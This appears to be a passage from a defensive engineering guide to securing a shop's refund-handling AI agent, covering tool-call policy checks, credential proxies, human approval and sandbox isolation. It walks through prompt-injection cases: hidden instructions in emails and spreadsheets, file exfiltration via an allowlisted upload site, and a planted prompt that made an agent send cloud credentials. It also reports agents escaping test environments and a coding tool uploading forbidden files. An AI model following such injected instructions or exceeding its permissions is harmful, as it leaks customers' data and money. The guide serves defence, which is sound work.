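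The support agent's Python tool creates the same opening as long as it shares a machine with the harness. The shop should move the policy check and the refund service to a machine where the agent has no account. It also has to use the sandbox to block Python from reaching the provider directly.

The check is fast enough to run on every tool call. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision. Running the check on another machine adds some network delay, but the model usually takes seconds to produce the tool call.

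The policy also has to come from a source the model can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic would ban model output from every stage of writing the policy, including drafts prepared long before release. That seems too strict for a small team, which might reasonably have a model draft rules and an employee read each line. The danger is that a rule changes during a conversation because of something the agent has just read.

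### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent can bypass a policy check if it finds the payment key and uses it elsewhere. The shop should first give the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, so that the shop can see which refunds the agent made and revoke its access without locking anyone else out. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate cryptographic keys for each agent and warns that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared or badly protected.

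Clinton describes two clear cases, an agent with a service account that does one job and an agent that uses the credentials of a person who is at the keyboard and responsible for the result. He is more worried about agents that use someone's identity in systems that person isn't watching, because nobody can say afterwards who was responsible. The support agent works overnight with no one at the keyboard, so it should have a service account.

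An identity shows who is acting, but it shouldn't give standing permission to act. OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the agent and to whoever started the work. The harness exchanges it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one kind of action. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a similar sample policy for banking. Each permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold permission to check the balance, and the recipient must come from a trusted source. Someone who stole such a token would have 30 seconds to make one payment to a recipient the policy already accepts, whereas a stolen ordinary payment key could be used until somebody noticed.

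The real secret can stay out of the agent's reach altogether if a proxy adds it at the last moment. The shop's refund service can do this job:

1. The policy check allows Okoro's refund and signs a token naming the agent, order 4417, 3,500 pence and an expiry time 30 seconds away.
2. The harness sends the refund request and the token to the refund service. Neither the harness nor the Python environment has the payment key.
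3. The service verifies the signature, compares the token with the request and marks the token as spent.
4. It adds the payment key, forwards the request to the provider and returns only the result.

Anthropic uses a proxy of this kind in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. In remote sessions the agent runs in a temporary sandbox, and the proxy outside it adds the real credentials when the agent calls a connected service. According to Clinton, the sandbox should never hold "a credential worth stealing".

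The proxy prevents theft of the key, but a deceived agent can still get the proxy to use it. The refund service therefore has to require a valid token every time, since a service that signed whatever it received would let the agent do most of what it could do with the key itself. OpenAI points out that after a credential broker stops issuing new tokens, the old ones keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. The shop's tokens last only 30 seconds, so it can wait for them to expire.

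### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

The support agent could easily make the same mistake. It can read every order in the database, but Okoro is entitled to see only her own. If she politely asks where her neighbour's sofa is going, the agent can look it up, with no hidden text involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. A user outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

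The agent should act only with permissions that both it and the requester have. The order lookup should take the customer's identity from the task record and give the model no way to supply another. The database then returns only Okoro's orders, whatever she writes. The same rule applies to staff. If only managers may refund more than £50, a junior employee shouldn't be able to issue a £200 refund through the agent.

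Some evidence suggests that verifying who is making a request adds protection that limits on argument values do not. Kodathala replayed nine incidents from a study in which 20 researchers had spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. A policy that checked only each call's arguments stopped four of the nine, while one that also verified who was asking stopped all nine. Kodathala built the more successful system and chose the comparison, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere.

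Identity checks don't stop a harmful call when the requester has the authority to make it. Suppose a manager asks the agent to work through the day's returns, and one customer's email hides an instruction to refund an unrelated order. The manager may refund any order, so the call passes the check. The harness can avoid this by opening a separate task for each return, with that customer's identity attached.

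### Permitted calls that still do harm

A policy that checks where an agent sends data can still miss what the data contains. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that has to upload a status report. Its sandbox blocks the network, so a program outside the sandbox sends approved requests for it. With the sandbox alone, no attack did any harm, but the agent finished only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Adding the outside program restored the uploads, but it also sent out secrets that the agent, following injected instructions, had put in reports addressed to the approved service.

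Singh and Srinivasa then tried checking the contents. A filter that blocked any complete line from the secrets file kept all the useful work, but two attacks got past it by sending a secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate small experiment, they allowed only one exact text, which stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. After they made the comparison ignore formatting, both reports went through and both attacks still failed. These experiments used one model and few tasks, and the last had only four runs, so they demonstrate the problem better than they measure any remedy.

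The shop will face this problem if it lets the agent send replies by itself. Okoro's address would be a permitted destination, but the reply could contain somebody else's phone number. With a safer tool, the model would choose a template and code would fill in the details from Okoro's own order.

A list of approved payees has a similar weakness. It blocks payments to strangers, but an injected instruction can still send money to the wrong approved payee. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and tests it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, some with injected instructions. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded against two undefended models 46.5% and 44.1% of the time. With the checks in place, no attack counted as successful, but some injected payments still went to payees the user already knew.

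### Human approval as a control with limits

Some calls need human judgement as well as fixed rules. A person should approve actions that are costly, hard to reverse or visible outside the company, unless code can confirm from independent records that the action is right. At the shop, a person should approve refunds over £50, refunds that rest on the customer's word, and replies to customers. Order lookups don't need approval, because the lookup tool already limits what they return. The agent shouldn't be able to take some actions even with approval. Clinton advises a company that fears losing its production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools.

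A reviewer can only judge what the screen shows. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since the name of a familiar service isn't enough. For a scratched table, the shop's manager might see this:

> Refund £45.00 to the card that paid for order 4502. The courier recorded the order as delivered and signed for. This customer has had two earlier refunds in 60 days. The customer's photograph and message are attached.

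Code should fill in those facts from the shop's databases, because if the model writes the summary, instructions injected through an email can shape what the manager reads. The earlier refunds matter because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A £45 refund looks fine to a manager who doesn't know it is the third.

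The refund service should also accept each approval only once, and only for the exact order and amount that the manager saw on the screen. If the model changes either the order or the amount, the manager has to decide again.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval designs and found that most production prompts show only a raw command on a single line. The command may not show the reviewer what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

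That paper also has some of the best figures on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. Human review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had told the agent to go ahead without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports fall into both groups. These reports show that people switch off a control that interrupts them hundreds of times, but they can't show how often approval works, since nobody reports a prompt that stopped a mistake.

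Asking less often may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote standing rules for what an agent could do, including when it had to ask. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the agent's task, but they approved more of those actions than participants in the other groups. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people approved 133 (about 90%) and the other 15 ran automatically. Fatigue may not be the reason, since the experiment didn't measure it. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already done the careful thinking. Either way, an approval is weak evidence that somebody considered the action.

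One common response is to have a second model review each call. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer no other alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little control over how the reviewing model decides. Results from Claude Code's auto mode suggest that such reviewers can work well. However, OpenAI says such a check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The shop could let a model refer more refunds to a person for review, but should not let it approve any that the rules would escalate.

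The shop has few enough refunds for human review to work. If 10 of its 30 daily refunds are for lost parcels and code can approve them, a person reviews the other 20, which takes 40 minutes a day at two minutes each. With 300 refunds a day, review would take more than six hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving requests without reading them. To check for this, the shop can add a fake request that should be rejected every week or so and count how many the reviewer catches. It should also leave out any "always allow" button, because a tired reviewer could permanently change the policy with one click.

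### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Even with the checks described so far, a stranger's email can still influence which call the model makes. A more ambitious approach is to change the agent so that untrusted text can't choose its actions.

The simplest version is plan-then-execute. The model writes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted content, and ordinary code carries out the steps. If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the plan is to read the messages and write a summary. If one of the messages contains an instruction to send the last fifty emails to a stranger, the instruction can't add a sending step, because the plan is already fixed.

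The support agent doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted content. The shop's developer can instead write a plan in which the agent reads the message, looks up that customer's orders, classifies the complaint, and then proposes a refund or a draft. The email then affects only which of the prepared branches the agent takes.

An agent limited to a fixed plan has to hand over to a person if a customer asks something the developer didn't foresee. Automated planning can also fail. *SPA* (2026), which presents a plan-first design for agents that keep information between requests, describes two common reasons why a run stops early. The system's data-flow rules may reject the plan, or the system may fail to match an abstract step to a real tool.

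A fixed sequence also doesn't protect the values that pass through it. If the plan is to find a supplier's email address in a document and send the invoice there, a false address in the document redirects the invoice without changing any step.

Splitting the model in two deals with part of this problem. A privileged model sees the trusted request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model might read Okoro's email and return "lost", one of five allowed complaint types, and the privileged model would continue from there. The email can still mislead the quarantined model into choosing the wrong type, but it can't pass a command to the privileged model, because only one of the five words can get through. Free text is harder to handle safely. Code can store the quarantined model's summary and put it into a draft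 without showing it to the privileged model, but the summary is still untrusted.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. Singh and Srinivasa summarise it as a split between planning and execution in which every value carries its own permissions, so that untrusted data can't direct the program. In the invoice example, the address would carry a label showing it came from the document. A rule on the sending tool could then require an address from the company's supplier list, so the system would stop the call or ask a person. For the shop, the labels could keep text from another customer's record out of a draft to Okoro.

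Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent solves 84%, so the agent loses about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. The proof covers the actions that data can cause the program to take, and it depends on someone writing suitable rules for each tool. It doesn't guarantee that a document's contents are true, so a summary of a dishonest email may still mislead its reader.

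### What access control costs in lost tasks

Access-control systems check each tool call without changing the agent's design. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that developers can add to an existing agent with about ten lines of code. A small client intercepts each tool call and sends its details to a server, which allows the call, denies it or holds it for review. The rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and earlier calls in the session, so a rule could forbid sending email after the agent has opened a customer's file. The server can also consult a language model or a person. The architecture is sensible, but the paper reports no measurements of attack success or task completion, so a team can't tell from it how well the framework works.

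*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task and update it as the agent learns more. Tool calls that match no rule fail. A deterministic solver compares each update with the existing policy and automatically applies it if it only removes permissions. An update that adds permissions needs approval, so an email containing injected instructions can't expand the agent's permissions on its own. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

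Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand and tested the system on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacked ones. The table shows both systems' results beside CaMeL's:

| System on AgentDojo | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Not given as a rate | 77%, down 7 points |
| Progent, in its developers' test | 39.9% to 1.0% | 76.3%, down 3.1 points |
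| Progent, rerun by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 45.6% to about 5% | 68.0%, down about 13 points |
| AGENTCAP with GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 78.4%, down 3.1 points |
| AGENTCAP with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | Down 7.2 points |

Progent's two results depend heavily on who ran the test. Singh and Srinivasa, who give the task figures for the developers' test, report that its default setting approved added permissions automatically, so the low attack rate didn't depend on a vigilant reviewer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent's generated policies often blocked legitimate calls because the calls contained values the model hadn't allowed for. They have a competing system to promote, but their explanation is plausible.

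AGENTCAP would probably interfere with more legitimate tasks in practice, because its policies drew on the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, and a shop doesn't get a list of everything its customers will ask. Each result also comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. The lack of adaptive attacks matters less here than it did for the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, because rewording an email doesn't change whether a recipient is on a list. But an adaptive attacker would look for gaps in the policy, and there were some. The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o used arguments that no rule covered or fields that nobody had marked as untrusted, or aimed only to change the agent's written answer.

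How much a loss of three to seven points matters depends on what happens to the failed tasks. At the shop, they go to an employee who would have handled them anyway. If the agent handles 100 messages a day, the employee gets three to seven more. The loss would matter more for an agent that runs unattended for hours, since one wrongly refused call could waste all the work before it.

### What the shop needs before release

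For a first release, the shop needs the strict schema, the task record, the deny-by-default check on every call and the limits in the refund service. It also needs a separate identity for the agent, a payment key that the agent never holds, and human approval for consequential actions that code can't confirm. A competent developer could build these controls in a week or two, because the agent has only a handful of tools. If any one is missing, a single hidden instruction could make the agent misuse money or customer records, with little to stop it. The shop must also record every decision, including refusals, to know whether the checks are working.

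The baseline includes short-lived tokens wherever the payment provider or the shop's own service can issue them. If an outside service offers only a permanent key, the proxy can hold that key and accept short-lived tokens from the agent.

CaMeL-style tracking, policies written by a model and signatures on every message can wait. They take more work to build and maintain, and the shop's narrow tools already remove many of the choices they protect. A developer-written plan takes little enough work to include now if the agent's tasks are as predictable as the shop's. Data tracking is more urgent for a general office assistant, which may have to send any document to any recipient, so nobody can list the permitted values in advance.

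### The Agent Control Standard

A company whose agents use different frameworks would have to write these checks several times. The Agent Control Standard aims to prevent that. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where a harness pauses to consult outside code, and how safety policies can act through them. A security team could then write a policy once and apply it to agents across frameworks.

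In AOS, a specification documented on OWASP's *Supported hooks* page, the harness sends the tool's name, its inputs and the session's details to the outside code before a tool runs. That code can allow the call, deny it or have it run with modified inputs. It has no separate response for escalation, so the shop would have to deny the refund and open a request for the manager. Modified inputs also need care, because a call that changes after approval is no longer the call the manager approved.

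Microsoft has a similar project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, where a check can allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, a single policy file stops an email agent from writing to outsiders and works in both Python and Node programs. The example has a beta version number.

OWASP's standard also looks young. A public copy of the *Agent Control Standard* repository labels version 0.1 a public preview, and its roadmap schedules a working agent that supports "deny" and "modify" for version 3. A team with one agent can write its own check now and keep the rules in a separate file so they are easier to move to a standard later. Either standard would give the shop a common place to attach its refund rules, but the shop would still have to set the £50 limit itself.

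## Sandboxing tool execution

The shop can check a refund because code can compare the order number and amount with a database. The support agent's Python tool takes only one argument, the program to run, and no rule can reliably tell from a program's text what it will do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that software that inspects tool calls can't see what a new process does once it starts. The shop therefore needs a sandbox, an execution environment that limits the files, network destinations and system resources a program can reach. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, enforces those limits on every process inside.

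Suppose a trade customer, Hallam Interiors, attaches a spreadsheet listing 60 chairs and asks for a refund for the 14 that arrived damaged. The agent writes a short Python program to add up the prices. Instructions in a hidden cell could cause the agent to write a very different program, so the sandbox has to limit what that program can do.

### What a sandbox has to limit

The first limit is on reading files. The program needs one spreadsheet, so it shouldn't be able to open other customers' attachments or the harness's settings. NVIDIA recommends this limit but doesn't make it mandatory, probably because a coding agent has to read some of the developer's own files. The shop should treat it as mandatory, since an attacker would want other customers' files.

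Limits on writing to files matter because some files run automatically. On many computers, for example, `~/.zshrc` runs each time a developer opens a terminal. If a sandboxed program can add a line to that file, the line will later run outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions. NVIDIA's mandatory controls therefore block writes outside the agent's working folder.

They also block writes to configuration files inside the folder. Many coding agents read settings from the project they are working on, and those settings can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related flaw in Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A hook in a downloaded project could therefore run before the user had agreed. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude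 Code read the settings only after the user accepts. NVIDIA would let a person edit such files by hand but would never let the agent change them, even with approval.

The remaining mandatory control limits egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file limits and egress limits each fail without the other. If the shop limited only files, the program could still send Hallam's prices to a stranger or connect to the shop's database from inside the company's network. If the shop limited only egress, the program could add a line to the harness's start-up script. That line would run with the harness's network access the next time the harness started, and could send out everything the harness can read.

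A test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these limits can't depend on the model. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, it contained nothing the model's defences would treat as suspicious. Either a read limit on the credentials folder or an egress limit would have stopped the theft.

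The sandbox also has to limit processes, memory and time. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can freeze the machine, and a small compressed spreadsheet can expand until it fills the memory. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a container that limits a coding agent to 200 processes and sets fixed limits on its memory and processor use. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, sets limits on the sandboxes in which it trains agents. The example in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and stops the sandbox after 300 idle seconds.

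A team that rents its sandboxes also needs a spending limit. The developer site LogRocket lists one hosted service at $0.108 per processor-hour, plus a charge for memory. If each of the 10,000 emails in the earlier model-fee example starts a one-core sandbox that stops after a minute, the processor time costs about $18. If a fault leaves all the sandboxes running for a day, that time costs about $26,000. The shop should therefore cap both the number of sandboxes running at once and the length of each run.

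### Four kinds of isolation

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a hostile program take over the whole machine, so the main difference between sandboxes is how much of the host's kernel the program can reach.

The lightest sandboxes apply operating-system rules to an ordinary process. On Linux, bubblewrap restricts which files a program can see, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Seatbelt does a similar job on a Mac. Claude Code uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, and sends network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. Its seccomp filter for Linux is optional. According to Anthropic's documentation, the filter blocks local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. A team should install the filter, because a sandboxed program might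 otherwise use a socket to get a program with more privileges to act for it.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products, and the one built on ordinary containers had the same kernel version inside as the host. If a program can trigger a kernel flaw on the host, it may therefore be able to trigger it from inside the container too.

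gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program. It answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 that its filter allows. The separation isn't complete, since *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host.

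A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. To reach the host, a hostile program usually has to break out of the guest kernel and then out of the virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the guest. Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, is allowed to make only 55 different system calls to the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker because it isolates jobs strongly and starts fast enough to give each one its own machine.

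| Isolation | What it shares with the host | Typical start-up | Running cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and any files the rules expose | About 30 ms for bubblewrap | Very little | Commands on a developer's own computer |
| Container | The kernel | 250 to 300 ms | About 50 MB of memory idle, 200 MB at peak | Code the team mostly trusts |
| gVisor | A limited set of system calls, and some stored files | About 200 ms | File reads 20 to 40% slower | Untrusted code on a rented server |
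| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | 100 to 200 ms | More memory than a container | Hostile code, or many customers on one machine |

The start-up times are rough and come from different machines. Most are from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a sandbox that is built on operating-system rules and starts in about 6 ms. The open-source project agentkernel, in its *Benchmarks*, measured 195 ms for a simple command in a Firecracker microVM and about 250 ms in a container it had prepared in advance, but Huang and colleagues describe microVMs as slower to start than containers.

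These differences matter little to the shop. With 100 messages a day, a start-up time of 300 ms instead of 30 ms adds a total of 27 seconds of waiting. Getting Python's packages ready can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container whose image (the packaged set of files it starts from) was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack one layer of packages. With the image already present, importing a single large package took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a saved copy of the sandbox's memory cut this to 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. The shop can get most of the benefit by storing the image on the machine in advance.

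Sandboxing also adds little overhead for one agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gives memory figures for containers. The number of sandboxes that fit on one machine matters more to a company running thousands of them. One of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs.

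Some programs behave differently under gVisor because it reimplements Linux. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports results for 74,379 software tasks run both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. After the team fixed several faults, 86.91% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. Before the fixes, gVisor's rate was 85.18%, and one fault had kept a processor core 96.6% busy doing nothing useful. The comparison is fair because both systems ran the same tasks, although the engineers had already chosen gVisor and published on its website. A team with unusual software should still try it under gVisor first.

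### Choosing between gVisor and a microVM

NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation to gVisor, and gVisor to anything that shares the host's kernel directly. That order is sensible, but a particular product's set-up can change it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked which of 14 kernel functions associated with past attacks a program could reach from inside each sandbox. It could reach 5 in gVisor and 11 in the container product. Of the three microVM products, the Firecracker one exposed 7 and the others 11 and 12. The product that exposed 12 left the host's virtualisation device open to its guests. Reaching a function doesn't mean an attack on it will succeed, so these counts don't show that containers are as safe as microVMs. But a security reviewer who is told that an agent's tools run in a microVM still needs to know which product it is and how it is set up.

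Sandbox software also needs prompt updates. In the same study, the Firecracker product's default self-hosted set-up had stayed on one version of Firecracker for 399 days. Slow updates are becoming more dangerous. Clinton reports that AI models are finding serious flaws in the Linux kernel that years of human review had missed.

gVisor on a separate rented server suits the shop. Tan and colleagues point out that gVisor runs inside an ordinary virtual machine, whereas they found that microVMs needed a physical server. The rented server adds a second barrier, because a program that escaped from gVisor would find no payment key or order database there. A hosted microVM service would also work, but the shop would then be sending its customers' attachments to another company.

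### Setting up the Python tool

The harness stays where it is and sends each program to a small runner on the new server. Anthropic arrived at a similar split for Claude Cowork. The whole agent first ran inside a virtual machine, so a failed start made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. The shop can set up its own version in this order:

1. Build an image with Python and the spreadsheet packages already installed. The program then has no reason to download anything.
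2. Create a fresh sandbox for each customer's task. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a sandbox which persists across users can carry one session's contents into another.
3. Make the base read-only and provide one writable folder with a size limit. Copy in only the files that this task needs.
4. Put no secrets inside. A program often inherits passwords and keys through environment variables, so the runner should start it with an empty set.
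5. Remove administrator powers and set the limits on processes, memory and processor time.
6. Refuse all network traffic, unless the tool needs a particular site and can reach it through a proxy.
7. Return the result and destroy the sandbox.

With Docker, a common program for running containers, one command covers most of this:

```
docker run --rm --name task-8812 \
  --runtime=runsc \
  --network=none \
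  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /work:rw,size=100m,mode=1777 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/tasks/8812/in,dst=/in,readonly \
  --user=1001 --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --pids-limit=200 --memory=512m --cpus=1 \
  refund-python:2026-12 python /in/program.py
```

`runsc` selects gVisor. The program can read Hallam's spreadsheet in `/in` and write scratch files in `/work`, which exists only in memory. The `--rm` option deletes the container when the program ends. Docker has no option here to limit total running time, so the runner kills the container from outside after 60 seconds. The model supplies `program.py` and the runner supplies everything else, because a model that could edit this command could remove the limits.

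The runner returns only the first few thousand characters that the program prints. Returning text instead of copying files out avoids a risk from symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A hostile program can leave such a link, and software that follows it may copy data from the host. Anthropic advises resolving symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed.

The program's printed result is still untrusted content, because a spreadsheet with falsified figures can produce a false total. If the program prints £840, the refund still goes through the policy check and then to a manager.

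### When the tool needs the internet

The shop's program may later need an exchange rate for a customer who paid in euros. The simplest solution is to have the harness fetch the rate and put it in `/in`, so the sandbox still needs no network. A coding agent that installs packages is harder to run without a network. The coding agent that Singh and Srinivasa tested failed many harmless runs when its sandbox blocked all traffic.

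An allowlist proxy gives a sandboxed agent limited network access. The proxy is a separate program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved sites and refuses the rest. It only works if it is the sandbox's only route to the network. Clinton requires a proxy that the agent's environment can't reconfigure or bypass. *Steerability via constraints* uses a firewall rule that rejects every connection from the agent's user account except those to the proxy's address and port.

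For requests the list doesn't cover, NVIDIA suggests asking a person each time and never saving the answer, since one legitimate approval could let a later attack through. That suits a developer at a keyboard, but the support agent works overnight, so its proxy should refuse these requests.

The main weakness of an allowlist is that an approved site may accept uploads. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company Prompt Armor found this flaw in January 2026. Cowork could reach only approved sites, but one of them was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Prompt Armor planted hidden instructions together with its own key for that service. The agent uploaded the user's files to Prompt Armor's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

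Anthropic now advises treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the site offers. It added a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The allowlist in *Steerability via constraints* includes GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can upload files, so it would need a similar check to protect confidential code.

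A stricter proxy can limit the type of request and the exact page as well as the site. Most web traffic is encrypted, however, and Wang and Zheng explain that the proxy can read a program's requests only if the program trusts a certificate from the sandbox. Otherwise, the proxy can check only the destination.

Name lookups can leak data too. Before a program connects to a site by name, it sends the name to a name server to get the site's numerical address. A program can leak an order number by looking up `order-4417.attacker.example`. The lookup carries the order number to the attacker's name server, even if the firewall blocks every connection afterwards. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted name servers. That helps only if those servers also refuse unknown names, because an ordinary name server will forward the lookup to the attacker's server. It is safer to give the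 sandbox no name server and let the proxy look up approved names.

An attacker can also change where an approved name points after a check has passed. Sandlock prevents this by looking up each approved name once at the start and using that address for the rest of the run.

### Tools and traffic outside the sandbox

A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover its file tools, hooks or connections to outside tool servers, which still run directly on the computer. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates these too. Even then, the text the model reads goes to the model's provider, so a company that can't share customer data with that provider needs a contract or a different model.

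The harness itself may send data that the user doesn't expect. Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* describes tests of the coding tool Grok Build in July 2026. A researcher known as Cereblab recorded the tool's traffic while it worked on a 12 GB project, and about 5.1 GiB had left the machine before the recording stopped. The upload ran in the background, separately from the coding task, and included fake secrets planted in the project and files that the researcher had told the agent not to read. Cereblab later found that the uploads had stopped. Roy and Narang were writing for Docker, which sells controls for this problem, but anyone can repeat the test. A sandbox around shell commands alone would not have stopped the uploads, because Grok Build sent them from outside the shell.

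Isolation can also hide an agent from a company's own security team. Many companies install software that monitors the programs on each computer. Anthropic's customers found that this software could detect Cowork's virtual machine but nothing inside it. The shop's runner should therefore keep its own record of each program it runs and the result.

### Evidence that sandboxing helps

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary and had to ask only before crossing it. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of prompts, so most prompts were probably adding little protection. The 84% is the best-known figure for sandboxing, but it measures convenience, and there seems to be no comparable figure for how many attacks a sandbox stops.

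Many developers still run coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 80 people recruited through personal and university contacts. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The obstacles included setting up tools again and sharing files with the sandbox. A support agent avoids most of these problems because nobody needs to work inside its sandbox.

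Sandboxes can fail, so it makes sense to test and monitor them. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems. In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test agents' hacking skills or use them in cyber defence. It recommends modelling how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, giving it short-lived credentials, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The guidance excludes production systems, but the same advice applies to the shop's server, where a stranger's email can influence the code that runs.

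### Acceptance tests

A sandbox can look correct but fail to block anything. In InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, Mark Bartlett describes trying several ways to cut an agent's network access on Linux. One used a standard system setting meant to block the network, but it let all traffic through without an error message. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* reports that when GitHub released a tool to check its coding assistant's settings, it warned that badly formed settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

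The shop should therefore test each limit by trying to break it. Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with ten short checks, some of which should succeed and some of which should fail, and all ten behaved as intended. The successful ones matter because a sandbox in which Python doesn't start would pass every test that expects a refusal. A similar list for the support agent could look like this:

| What the test program tries | Correct result |
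|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet in `/in` and write a file in `/work` | Both work |
| Read another task's folder or the runner's settings | Fails |
| Change the spreadsheet, or any file in the base image | Fails |
| Print every environment variable | Shows no password or key |
| Connect to an outside site by name, then by numerical address | Both fail |
| Connect to the order database and the refund service | Both fail |
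| Look up an invented name under a domain the shop owns | No query reaches the shop's name server |
| Start 300 processes | The limit stops it |
| Use 1 GB of memory | The system stops the program |
| Run forever | The runner kills it after 60 seconds |
| Look for a file that the previous task left in `/work` | Finds nothing |
| Print the kernel's version | Shows gVisor's version, not the host's |

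The shop tests a connection by numerical address because a connection by name can fail when lookups are broken, even if the network is open. The last row detects a runner that has gone back to ordinary containers, perhaps after an update. If the shop later adds a proxy, it should also check that an approved site works, that an unapproved one is blocked, and that the proxy rejects an upload made with somebody else's key. A fake customer record in the test folder makes leaks easier to find, because the shop can search outgoing traffic for it.

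A developer should write these checks as a fixed program and run it through the same runner the agent uses. Asking the model to attempt them is less reliable because it might refuse, and a refusal would look the same as a working limit. The checks take a few minutes to run. The shop should run them before release and after every change to the image, the server or the runner, and should stop the Python tool if any check gives the wrong result.

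## Validating what the agent writes to memory

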